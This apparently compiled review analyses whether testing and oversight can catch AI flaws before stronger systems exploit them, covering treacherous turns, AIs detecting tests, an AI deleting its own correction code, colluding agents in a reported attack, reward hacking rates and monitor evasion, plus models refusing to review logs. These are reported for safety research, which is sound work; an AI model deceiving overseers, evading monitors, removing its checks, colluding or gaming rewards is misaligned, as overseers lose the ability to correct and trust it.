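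According to Arbital's *We can imagine two regimes*, an AI that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation could make tens of thousands of errors, possibly in many systems at once, before a person intervened. The post treats this as a failure of learning, because an AI that has wrongly predicted a hundred times that it is in a simulation should generalize from those errors. Christiano went further in a comment and called it a critical learning failure for an AI to assume that it is equally likely to be any of its copies. The prospect of an AI learning from its errors is reassuring when each error is small and visible, but much less so if the first error is serious, such as handing the company's accounts to an imaginary superintelligence.

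Human overseers could have the same trouble. Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering* describes an AI that does whatever its user would recommend after thinking about the situation at enormous length in a hypothetical environment. The hypothetical user might become convinced that they are in a simulation and behave erratically. Testing couldn't reveal this, because nobody can actually run the deliberation. Dai had made the same complaint about an earlier plan of this type in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*.

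Engineers could presumably look for these flaws by training beliefs about simulations into a model, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about the grader. But they can only train in beliefs they have thought of, and an agent that reasons better than they do may arrive at one they haven't.

Beliefs about simulations are one case of Yudkowsky's third mechanism, which he called "revving into the red", in which part of the system behaves differently under heavier computation. In another example, an agent weighs each outcome by its probability and places no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. It makes sensible choices while it considers only ordinary possibilities. With more computing power, it applies the same formula to strange ones too. If it gives a one in a trillion chance to the idea that paying a certain stranger would save a quadrillion lives, it values the payment at 1,000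 lives on average, which outweighs the accountant's instructions.

The agent may also contain search processes that look for good plans or explanations. Given enough computing power, such a process might produce something that reasons strategically for itself and tries to take control of the larger agent. Tests with little computing power would show nothing unusual, because the process would not have produced such a reasoner yet.

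### Danaher's objection

The philosopher John Danaher raised what he considered a forceful objection to stories of this kind, which he called the safety test objection. People could test an AI in a confined environment before releasing it, and rigorous enough tests should ensure that it posed no threat to humanity's survival.

Arbital lists several ways this could fail even without a change of context. The developers who move fastest may not be the careful ones. The AI may influence the outside world through the people watching it. Developers may also relax their standards. Suppose someone tries to write a sorting program by generating random code and keeping only programs that sort correctly. The filter is perfect, but nothing passes it, and eventually someone gets frustrated enough to loosen it. A rigorous safety test could be weakened in the same way if safe AIs are rare among the AIs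 that people know how to build.

Yudkowsky's main reply concerned an AI that knows it is being tested. Suppose a man is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. On Tuesday, you repeatedly ask him for five-dollar bills, and he hands them over every time. Both an honest benefactor and a con man would do that, so if you started with odds of one to nine that he is a con man, the odds would still be about one to nine after a hundred bills.

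Danaher saw a serious problem with accepting this, because it seemed to imply that no amount of empirical evidence could ever rule out a treacherous turn. In a later paper, he compared the worry to sceptical theism, the view that evils in the world may serve some good purpose of God's that people can't see. If an AI's good behaviour can always hide bad intentions, then smallpox and malaria could likewise hide God's good intentions.

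Yudkowsky agreed that watching a strategic agent's short-term behaviour can't give strong evidence about its long-term behaviour, but he denied that this makes all evidence useless. He suggested monitoring the AI's thoughts and keeping a permanent record of them, to catch its first intention to hide something before it had learned how. Similarly, you might do business only with people who had worn a thought recorder since birth. That standard would be demanding, but somebody could meet it, so the worry doesn't rule out every possible reassurance.

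He also thought the comparison with God failed. Anyone who imagines being a con man can see at once why he would practise a warm handshake, but nobody who had never heard of smallpox would predict that a benevolent being would create it.

The reply seems right about the con man, but it doesn't apply equally to every test. Five dollars is nothing to someone who expects ten billion. If you asked for a million dollars on Tuesday, a con man with little money would have to refuse. A test is informative when the wrong kind of agent would have to sacrifice a lot to pass it. Most tests require almost no sacrifice from a patient agent, which gives up a small gain today but nothing that it really wants.

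The reply also assumes that the con man can tell the real transaction from a rehearsal. If he couldn't, he would risk missing the ten billion every time he behaved honestly.

### Tests that look like real use

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, models this idea mathematically. An overseer wants to give an agent a task but doesn't know whether the agent is aligned. The agent can take a good action or a bad one. If she deploys it, she gains G from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one. An aligned agent has the same payoffs as she does. A misaligned agent gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If she never deploys the agent, both get 0. She can't punish it or limit what it can do.

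An agent that can recognise tests will behave well in all of them, so the tester learns nothing from the results. In the model, she therefore erases the agent's memory after each of N tests and makes the tests look exactly like the real task. The agent knows the rules but not where it is in the sequence, so it can't decide to behave well in tests and badly afterwards. It can only choose a probability p of taking the good action each time.

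Suppose she uses the agent only if it behaves well in all N tests. A misaligned agent then expects to gain

pᴺ × [R(1 − p) − p].

The first factor is its chance of passing every test, and the second is what it gains on average from the real task. If it always behaves badly, it never gets to the real task. If it always behaves well, it gets there and takes an action it dislikes. Its best choice is in between, at

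p = N / (N + 1) × R / (R + 1).

With R = 1 and R = 9, the results are as follows.

| Number of tests | Good behaviour per test, R = 1 | Chance of passing all tests, R = 1 | Good behaviour per test, R = 9 | Chance of passing all tests, R = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 82% | 13% |
| 100 | 50% | practically 0 | 89% | 0.001% |

More tests make a misaligned agent behave better in each one, but they also give it more chances to slip. The second effect is always larger, so with enough tests, the overseer catches nearly every misaligned agent. An agent with more to gain from misbehaving is harder to catch, because it is willing to behave well more often to get the chance to misbehave.

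She may also prefer to use a misaligned agent that behaves well most of the time. If R = 9, she could accept any agent that behaves well in just under 90% of a long series of tests. Because a misaligned agent can't tell tests from real use, it would also behave well about 90% of the time in real use. If G = 1, it would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to her on average. This makes sense only if she can tolerate bad behavior the other 10% of the time. When the bad action is a disaster, G is tiny compared with the harm, and she should try to screen out misaligned agents altogether.

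She also has to commit to the 90% rule in advance, which she would not need to do for screening. Otherwise, if she thought even a misaligned agent was worth using, she would use it whatever the tests showed, and the agent would have no reason to behave.

An agent that remembers everything can still be unsure whether a task is real or a test if the number of tests is random. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, so that the agent's first task has a 1% chance of being real. A misaligned agent does best by misbehaving at once, and the overseer catches it 99% of the time. But the overseer must be willing to put an untested agent to work whenever the number drawn is 0. If she would rather run another test, and the agent knows this, the tests become worthless. Erasing the agent's memory avoids this problem.

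The case against such tests is that a capable agent would recognize them. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that AIs can already tell in many circumstances when somebody is testing them. OpenAI published an example in which a model had to say whether a text was part of a process developers use to oversee its behaviour. In its reasoning, the model guessed the text was a disguised example from an "oversight" dataset and named the research group it thought was responsible. Reality is also very hard to fake because it is huge and detailed, contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run, and includes a believable account of where the AI came from.

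A discussion of *distinguishing test from training* concedes that even a superintelligence could in principle be deceived about which of the two it is in. Its overseers would have to intercept every check it thought to make on the size of its world and give it a false memory of having seen the right answer.

*Imperfect Recall* partly answers these objections. In its model, the agent can notice clues about where it is, and screening still works with enough tests, as long as every clue it might see in real use also appears in tests with some minimum frequency. An agent that recognises 99% of tests can therefore still be caught by the other 1%, since about 100 of every 10,000 tests would look real to it. To evade screening, a misaligned agent needs some sign of real use that tests never reproduce, and the size and detail of the world might supply one.

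The model's more serious limitation is that the agent chooses between the same two actions in tests and in real use, and the overseer always recognises the bad one. To test whether the bookkeeping agent would take over the ratings program, the overseer has to build a convincing imitation of the program, including whatever weakness the agent would use, and she can't deliberately include a weakness she doesn't know about. The method therefore helps when an agent hides what it would do with a known option, but it doesn't help with an option that only the agent can think of. It also relies on keeping the agent unsure whether its world is real, which is awkward to encourage in an agent whose flaw depends on what it believes about that.

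### Which versions need a deceptive agent

In his exchange with Dai, Christiano said he didn't see how the argument against relying on tests could succeed without a treacherous turn. He expected a more intelligent agent to make fewer mistakes about what its overseer wanted, so any new danger seemed to require an agent working against her. The bookkeeping agent with its three options is a counterexample, at least for tests done before an upgrade. It deceived no one and made no mistake about U, but its clean record was no guide to what the stronger agent would do.

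| Version of the claim | Does it need a deceptive agent? |
|---|---|
| Tests of a weak agent miss an option that only a stronger one can find. | No |
| Tests miss a flaw that depends on a belief the agent doesn't hold yet. | No |
| Tests at low computing power miss a part that breaks at high power. | No |
| Tests miss an aim that the agent already has and is keeping to itself. | Yes |
| A strong agent goes on passing tests after it has found a flaw it intends to use. | Yes |

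An Arbital example from the first row directly concerns oversight. Programmers install code that detects a certain kind of bad thought, suspends the AI and lets them edit its goals. The code works in every test. A more advanced version of the AI then examines its own program, sees that this code can only hinder its current goals, and deletes the code, perhaps openly. The earlier version left the code alone because it had never considered what the code was for.

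If the strong agent isn't deceptive, an engineer could discover the problem by testing the agent itself somewhere that offers the same options but where a failure can't do much damage. She would see it delete the code or take over the ratings program, whereas a deceptive agent would leave her with another clean record. Christiano's remark is more plausible for the period that mainly interested him, after the upgrade, when people might still debug a stronger system while working with it. An agent that isn't hiding anything reveals the problem the first time it uses the flaw. But if that first use gives it control of the ratings, the logs and the off switch, it can do lasting damage without deceiving anyone.

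## Whether a flaw can be noticed before it can be used

If the first use of a flaw could give an agent control of the ratings, the logs and the off switch, somebody has to find the flaw before the agent uses it. Christiano thought somebody usually would. When Dai suggested that he might subvert the alien's oversight through a flaw, Christiano replied that the basic question was whether an agent becomes able to exploit a flaw as soon as it realises that such a flaw is possible, or could have noticed slightly earlier. If it could have noticed earlier, it could explain the problem to its overseers and they could correct it.

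### Four meanings of "before"

Christiano used "before" broadly, to mean a version of the agent that is less clever, has less time to think, has a weaker channel for influencing the world, or faces more scepticism and caution.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent could take over the ratings program by sending it a certain kind of file. Last year's version might have noticed that the program accepts files it shouldn't, without knowing how to write a harmful one. This year's version might notice this in a minute but need a day to write the file. A version that can only answer yes or no can't send a file, however clever it is. If an engineer opens every file on a separate computer first, an attempt would probably fail and expose the agent.

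Reducing an agent's intelligence or time makes it weaker, whereas restricting what it can output or adding checks makes a flaw harder to exploit without reducing the agent's understanding. Developers can therefore put even their strongest agent in a position where it notices more flaws than it can exploit. However, an agent that can only answer yes or no can warn that something is wrong but can't explain what.

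Christiano wrote that he didn't know whether he had ever seen a possible flaw that nobody could notice before it was exploitable in one of these senses. He added that he might be overlooking some, and that having no examples was "not such great reassurance". People can only list flaws that somebody has already noticed, so their lists will include few of the kind he was looking for.

An agent may be able to notice a flaw in an overseer's judgement only by using it. If the accountant tends to approve anything described as "standard practice", an agent may learn this by writing the phrase and getting a 1. Training can even produce behaviour that exploits a flaw no agent has noticed, as it did with the empty answers that Lyu and colleagues studied.

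Christiano's fallback for flaws that nobody can identify was that an agent can improve the system that oversees it before it improves its own mind. Each new agent would then be overseen by a system that an almost equally capable agent had designed. He therefore thought the oversight would only have to handle an agent very slightly smarter than the designer of that oversight, never a radically smarter one. This would fail if improving the oversight took a large fraction of the effort needed to improve the agent, which he considered far-fetched.

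### A bug in the program that displays answers

Christiano illustrated his argument with a bug in the program that displays the agent's answers. Through this bug, a malicious answer could take over the computer and give the agent a high reward. To make the case as bad as he could, he supposed that the easiest way to exploit the bug is to release a "devourer" into the world, a program that is as intelligent as the agent and has maximally destructive aims.

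Even so, he didn't think the result had to be catastrophic. Slightly weaker agents would have helped design the system, and they could probably notice the bug and warn of it. He saw a problem only if no weaker agent could realise that such an attack was possible.

The developers could also have an equally intelligent agent check each answer before the program displays it. They could limit the checker's output to "possible exploit" or "not a possible exploit", which would leave it little scope for an attack of its own. Similarly intelligent agents could also help run the computer that displays the answers, which would make it harder to attack even if its original designers weren't experts.

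If the attack happened anyway, Christiano expected the other AIs in the world to contain the devourer before it did much damage, because it would not be much smarter than they were and the oversight system had controlled them well so far. In his general picture, an agent Y that is nearly as smart always comes before agent Z, so a failure of Z alone is not very dangerous. He thought arguments for catastrophe relied on a big gap in power between an AI and a human overseer, and a series of agents would bridge that gap.

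Other AIs might fail to contain a devouring AI even if they were just as intelligent. A burglar no smarter than the police can still empty a house because he chooses which house to rob and when. The devouring AI would also move first, and it might start with the computers that the other AIs need in order to respond.

### A model with two thresholds

For example, suppose a single number measures an agent's ability, and an agent can notice a certain flaw from ability 60 but can use it only from ability 65. Developers start with an agent at 50 and raise its ability by 10 at a time. The agent at 50 doesn't notice the flaw. The agent at 60 notices it but can't use it, and reports it, so the developers repair it before they build the agent at 70.

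Three changes break this.

| Change | Versions built | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 60, 70 | The agent at 60 reports the flaw in time. |
| The flaw becomes noticeable only at 65 | 50, 60, 70 | The agent at 60 sees nothing, and the agent at 70 can both see the flaw and use it. |
| Ability rises by 20 at a time | 50, 70 | The developers never build an agent that can see the flaw but not use it. |
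| The agent at 60 stays silent | 50, 60, 70 | The agent at 60 sees the flaw, and the agent at 70 uses it. |

Even without any of these changes, the warning depends partly on luck. If the versions had come at 46, 56 and 66, the steps would have been the same size, but none would have fallen between 60 and 65. Let N be the ability at which the flaw becomes noticeable, U the ability at which it becomes usable, and s the size of a step. Some version is certain to fall in the gap only if

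s ≤ U − N.

With larger steps and a random starting point, the chance is (U − N) / s, which is 50% for steps of 10 and 25% for steps of 20.

Developers can change these numbers. Suppose they restrict what each new agent can send out, and this raises the threshold for using the flaw from 65 to 80. Steps of 20 are then small enough for an agent to notice the flaw before any agent can use it. Even if the flaw becomes noticeable only at 65, where the two thresholds used to coincide, an agent at 70 could report it without being able to use it. But lifting the restriction lowers the threshold for use to 65 again, so the developers have to get the warning and repair the flaw before they lift it.

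*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Shah, Irpan and colleagues thought that a single leap from the chatbots of the time to an AI that made all human economic activity obsolete would very likely bring some major unforeseen problem. With smaller steps, developers can test their approach repeatedly and find the assumptions that start to fail as capabilities improve.

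Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research, which would leave people very little calendar time to notice and react to problems. The agent at 60 might then be the newest version for only a week. It could still report the flaw, but a repair that takes a month would come too late. Smooth progress in general ability may also hide a jump in one skill, such as finding weaknesses in a particular kind of program.

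A real system also has more than one flaw. If it has 20, and each has a 95% chance of being noticed in time, the chance that all of them are is about 36%.

### Agents that stay silent

Smaller steps and tighter restrictions don't help if the agent that sees the flaw says nothing, as Christiano accepted. He wrote that the concern seemed to rest on a treacherous turn, in which agent Y, benign in every earlier test, would join agent Z instead of helping people contain it. He agreed that this would happen with his question-answering design but didn't see why it would happen with the reinforcement learner, and he called this the crux of the argument.

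Whether Y reports a flaw depends on what it wants. Suppose the accountant gives a reward of 5 for reporting one. If the agent at 60 cares only about its own reward, it should report the flaw, because it can't use the flaw and gains nothing from what a later version might do with it. But the agent that wants its company to hoard cash may have reason to stay silent if it expects the agent at 70 to have the same aim, because the later agent could use the flaw to hoard a great deal of cash. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for agents that seek immediate reward than for agents whose aims extend beyond their own replacement.

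An agent can also fail to give a warning without any plan. Hall and Thompson tried to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 to review the logs of other AI agents for misbehaviour, but both models refused. They would probably have complied with different instructions, but Hall and Thompson kept close to the original wording so they could compare their results with earlier ones.

### Reviewers that share a defect

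Christiano's answer-display example uses many agents as reviewers. Using many reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses a flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, three reviewers all miss it 0.8% of the time. If they miss it because of a defect they all share, the figure stays at 20% no matter how many reviewers there are.

As an intermediate case, suppose 10% of flaws lie in a blind spot that all the reviewers share, and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall. Three reviewers together miss about 10.1%, and adding more reviewers cannot bring this below 10%.

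*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measures how often pairs of AI models make the same mistakes when they judge the same claims. In their written answers, the two models wrongly agreed on 13.3% of the false claims. The figure fell to 9.1% with probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. It fell only because the probes were more accurate. The two models' errors were still correlated, at 0.28 with probes compared with 0.25 with written answers.

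Such a correlation may look small, but it has a large effect. If two reviewers each make an error with probability e, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both make one is

e² + ρ × e × (1 − e).

With e = 20% and independent errors, both are wrong 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.25 doubles this to 8%.

Better models may have more similar blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was substantially higher among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports a strong link between capability and similar mistakes, after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions explained little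 of this link, and switching to a different type of network may not be enough to make the mistakes less similar.

This weakens the example of the display program, where slightly weaker agents help write the program and also look for its bugs. Whatever defect led them to write a bug may also stop them from seeing it. Copies of an agent can also share a tendency to keep quiet about a flaw, in which case a thousand copies give no more warning than one.

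### What it costs to be careful

Dai had said that only time pressure would justify giving a black-box design superhuman abilities. The display example didn't change his mind, because he distrusted theoretical safety arguments in general. Christiano agreed that no argument or test would remove all the risk, but he asked why the remaining risk should be greater for his designs than for others. He thought an AI with the right values programmed in from the start was by far the worst case for testing. If its builders made a mistake, it would generally show a treacherous turn, and it would have to work correctly in many environments that nobody had anticipated. With no time pressure, he would have people think the problems through without AI, perhaps for a very long time.

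They then argued about how much time pressure there would be, which depends on how many resources careful oversight takes. Christiano guessed that a more aggressive policy might save 1% of resources, and probably less. Dai thought this was far too low. If an AI invents an improvement to itself, a careless overseer approves it at once, while a cautious one first wants an explanation she can understand for why it is safe. Writing the explanation and waiting for her to absorb it could easily take more than 1% of the resources that went into the invention, or even more than 100%.

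Christiano replied that the overseer would ask for such an explanation only rarely. If she asks once in 10,000 times, and each explanation costs 100 times as much as the project it explains, the average extra cost is

1/10,000 × 100 = 0.01,

or 1% of the cost of the project. This is the random checking of counterfactual oversight, with the same condition that the agent can't tell when a check is coming.

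Dai objected that the AI would still have to predict what the overseer would decide if she did ask, which would mean modeling her and all the other AIs that might argue to her about the proposal. Christiano disagreed, saying the AI could choose a good action and work out how to defend it only if somebody asked. He accepted that the AI would have to do some thinking in advance, for example to make sure there was no decisive argument against the action, but said that choosing well requires this anyway.

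They also disagreed about how often an AI would need moral guidance. Dai expected it to face many everyday ethical questions while acquiring resources, and to lose time whenever it stopped to ask for guidance. Christiano thought that people pursuing his values with the options available at the time would need to ask him at most a dozen or so questions to get things basically right. Even a billion questions didn't seem like a big problem to him, though answering them would become a significant human occupation.

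The size of the gap matters because the advantage compounds. Christiano calculated that if 10% of the world started out malicious and had a 1% advantage, its share would grow only to 11% while the economy grew a thousandfold. His figure follows if a 1% advantage means growing 1% faster, since the malicious part then grows by a factor of 1,000^1.01, or about 1,070. On the same assumption, a 10% advantage would raise its share to about 18%, and a 100% advantage would raise it to 99%. People would therefore have to hurry if Dai's figure were right, whereas they could more or less wait if the advantage were 1%.

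Dai doubted that even a 1% gap was harmless, because when anyone can copy an AI, few people will hire one that is 99% as efficient as another. Christiano admitted that a 1% gain in productivity brings more than a 1% gain in profit. He suggested closing the gap with small taxes that fund safer projects, or with rules that set a minimum level of human involvement. Dai replied that people could copy a safe AI, make themselves its overseer and remove the mandatory checks. Christiano answered that evasion usually has a cost, and that a cost of only about 1% would be enough to deter it here. He thought things would more likely than not turn out well if the gaps were small.

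Neither of them measured the burden of oversight, so both were guessing. The size of that burden matters to the threshold model because a company in a hurry has reasons to take bigger steps, lift restrictions sooner and put off repairs. In a later comment, Dai added that an AI aligned with complex human values will be more complex than one that isn't, and that complexity makes a system harder to design, maintain and secure. Putting a human controller at the core of an AI adds this kind of complexity. So the machinery that makes an agent safer can also give the agent more places to look for flaws.

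### Supervisors that improve with the agent

An alternative to a series of slightly weaker overseers is an overseer that improves together with the agent. Christiano discussed this idea in writing with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, in December 2022.

Christiano described a simple scheme in which one AI, the planner, proposes plans, and a person evaluates a random sample of them with help from a second AI, the supervisor. If this works well enough, any plan that the planner knows people would dislike on reflection gets a low reward. Alfour asked what would happen if the supervisor could evaluate plans that unfold over a day, and the planner then learned to plan years ahead. The planner might propose something with terrible long-term consequences, and the supervisor and the person would approve it.

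Christiano asked how the planner would gain this ability without the supervisor gaining it too. Alfour suggested that the planner might go online and try ten teaching techniques, of which only the tenth works. But Christiano's supervisor learns from the same data. He was willing to imagine the planner and supervisor as two outputs of one neural network. One output proposes plans and earns reward when people, with the supervisor's help, judge the plans' consequences good. The other answers questions about the plans and earns reward when people judge its answers accurate. Whatever the network learns from the tenth technique is available to both outputs.

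In this plan, the supervisor's answers need only be at least as correct as the beliefs that the planner acts on, even if they don't predict the future perfectly. Christiano hoped for this because the supervisor could repeat those beliefs during training, so training should settle on something else only if that scores better. His research focused on how this could go wrong. The network might have information about a plan's consequences but not use it to answer the question. The accountant would then know less than the agent again, even though the network she was questioning had the information.

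Alfour also worried that the planner would become part of a larger system. It might store notes on the internet, use other programs and build new ones, until most of the important computation happened where the supervisor couldn't see it. Christiano thought this didn't explain the difficulty. If an AI is hard to align only because it will build a second AI that is hard to align, someone still has to explain why the second one is hard to align. Alfour pointed out that machines change much faster than human cultures. Christiano answered that their ability to deal with the changes would speed up too.

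His plan makes the supervisor less likely to lag behind the planner in ability, because the two share a network and therefore have the same knowledge. But they probably also share many blind spots. If the network has a hidden aim, that aim could also affect the supervisor's answers. An unrelated model would be less likely to share these defects but more likely to fall behind.

The two men also disagreed about warnings. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory in advance, and he gave a better than 50% chance that they could do the same for deceptive agents, if such agents proved to be a problem. He imagined an experiment in which an overseer corrects an AI whenever it tries to cheat. The AI behaves well until it is smart enough to incapacitate the overseer, and then does so without any earlier failed attempts. He expected the leading companies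 to find such a result compelling, and thought the concern might delay development by one to two years in a typical bad case. Alfour doubted that laboratory results would persuade anyone, and he expected no attempt in real life until an AI thought it had enough power to succeed.

### When small steps help

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on chains of overseers. They had AI models play four games, in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini" that is trying to evade it. They then gave each model a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

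1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with a 400-point disadvantage therefore wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' general ability, which they measured by ratings based on people's votes between AI answers. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the final AI were 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. In a chain, the first Guard oversees a slightly stronger AI, which then becomes the Guard for the next one, and every step has to succeed. The estimates use the best number of steps for each game.

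| Game | What the Guard does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two arguing AIs is right. | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for hidden harmful behaviour in a program. | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story. | 9.4% |

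Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

Their formula also shows when smaller steps help. The table below applies it to a 400-point gap, assuming that each player's skill at the game rises by one point for every point of general ability. The first column gives the Guard's lead over a Houdini of equal general ability.

| Guard's lead | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
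|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier for the Guard, but they also add contests that it must win. If the Guard has no lead, dividing the gap only makes it more likely to lose one. In the threshold model, small steps only helped, because an agent in the gap was certain to notice the flaw and report it. If the agent does so only some of the time, Christiano's argument works only if noticing a flaw is considerably easier than using it.

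The games give mixed evidence on this. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the Guards' skill rose faster with general ability than the Houdinis' did. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis' skill rose faster, but only because more capable models more often wrote working backdoors, which were no better at fooling the Guard. The games are much simpler than real oversight, the models were told to deceive, and stronger models have since replaced them. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, so it leaves out defects that pass from each overseer to the next.

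### AI monitors in use

*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes how AI companies, third-party organisations and governments use AI monitors to track other AI systems during training, testing and deployment. Hall and Thompson tested such monitors on transcripts that human reviewers had labelled. With false alarms on 5% of innocent transcripts, the best monitors caught nearly all cases of cheating on tasks and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities. Most of the hiding was artificial, since researchers had typically told the model to do it and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning.

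A monitor with these rates is less useful for finding a rare warning sign. Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, and 100 of them show an agent hiding an ability. The monitor would find 80 of the 100 and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

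A monitor may also adopt the perspective of the agent it is reviewing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, reports that the investigators' AI analyst often did this.

The break-in is a reason to doubt Christiano's expectation that agents of similar ability would restrain one that misbehaved. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, but its refusal didn't stop the others. These agents had similar training and were all trying to do well in the same evaluation, whereas Christiano's checkers would have the separate job of looking for exploits.

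The incident also bears on his disagreement with Alfour, because the agents acted in the real world long before they could have escaped human control permanently. Another investigator, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot but said it might be the last.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes a supervisor that specialises in one agent. Developers would train it on many varied experiments on that agent, then on oversight tasks whose answers they can verify, and finally on answering questions in ordinary language. They could ask it when the agent hides its abilities, or whether it has an aim it wouldn't admit to. Such a supervisor could know a great deal about the agent without being a copy of it, which might ease the conflict between keeping up with the agent and staying independent of it. But it can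 learn only from behaviour that the experiments bring out, and developers would have to repeat at least some of the work for each new agent.

In October 2026, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute reported in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that capabilities had advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee the most advanced systems, and that risks were emerging earlier, during development itself. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable, and found that many were weakening in the newest models, some faster than they had anticipated. In the threshold model, an agent that is harder to catch can use a flaw at a lower level of ability. This shrinks the gap in which somebody could give a warning,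 even if the flaw is as easy to notice as before.

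## What has been observed in AI systems

By late 2026, researchers had recorded many cases of an AI exploiting a flaw in the system that judged it. These cases alone don't show that the failure appears only once AIs are capable enough, because a weaker AI might have exploited the same flaw. Far fewer studies have compared weaker and stronger AIs on the same flaw, and their results conflict.

### Larger networks in simulated traffic

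In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they wrote a "true" reward and one or more slightly wrong versions, making nine design flaws in all. They trained agents on the wrong rewards and scored them on the true ones.

Pan and colleagues varied the agents' ability mainly by changing the size of their neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. They called this a phase transition.

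In one of the traffic cases, the agent controls cars that need to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short journeys, but they reward the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other drivers a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose 20 cars are on a 3 km road and one of them has to merge. If it merges, all 20 cars drive at 25 metres per second and take 120 seconds. If it waits on the ramp for an hour, the other 19 drive at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds each. The average speed rises from 25 to 28.5 metres per second, so the agent earns more reward, even though the average journey time rises from 120 to 275 seconds.

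Stopping a car takes no skill, so the small networks could have done it too, but they hadn't learned that it increased their reward. As in the bad cases of the threshold model, the behavior of earlier versions therefore gave no warning.

Most of the wrong rewards also had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, so the obvious test of checking that correlation would not have exposed them. Only the merging case had a negative correlation.

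Pan and colleagues then tried to detect the bad agents automatically. They gave each detector a small agent that people had checked, and the detector flagged agents that acted very differently from it. They measured how often a detector rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. One detector reached 88.9% on a traffic problem but 45.2% on the epidemic. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one problem.

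In four of the study's nine cases, greater ability did not make the outcome worse. One version of Riverraid rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the actual game. Two of the five harmful cases were also fairly mild. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar and counted as failures only because the true reward was the cost of treatment. In the epidemic simulation, they imposed restrictions early, which kept both infections and restrictions low on average but ignored the political consequences.

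### Whether stronger language models cheat more

The agents in those simulations had learned nothing about tests or graders, whereas a language model has learned a lot about both, and its developer has usually trained it not to cheat. As it improves, it may therefore find more flaws but exploit fewer of them.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways but finds mixed results on whether they cheat more often. A report by the software company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more often, except among OpenAI's models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less often. On METR's software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more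 often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way.

NIST, the US standards agency, counted how often agents solved challenges in Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges, by finding the answer online. It identified three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for nine other models. Four cases are far too few to establish a trend. NIST said cheating could become a larger threat to evaluations if more capable models also become better at finding new ways to cheat.

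The security company Gray Swan launched the widest recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results from across the range.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
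| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

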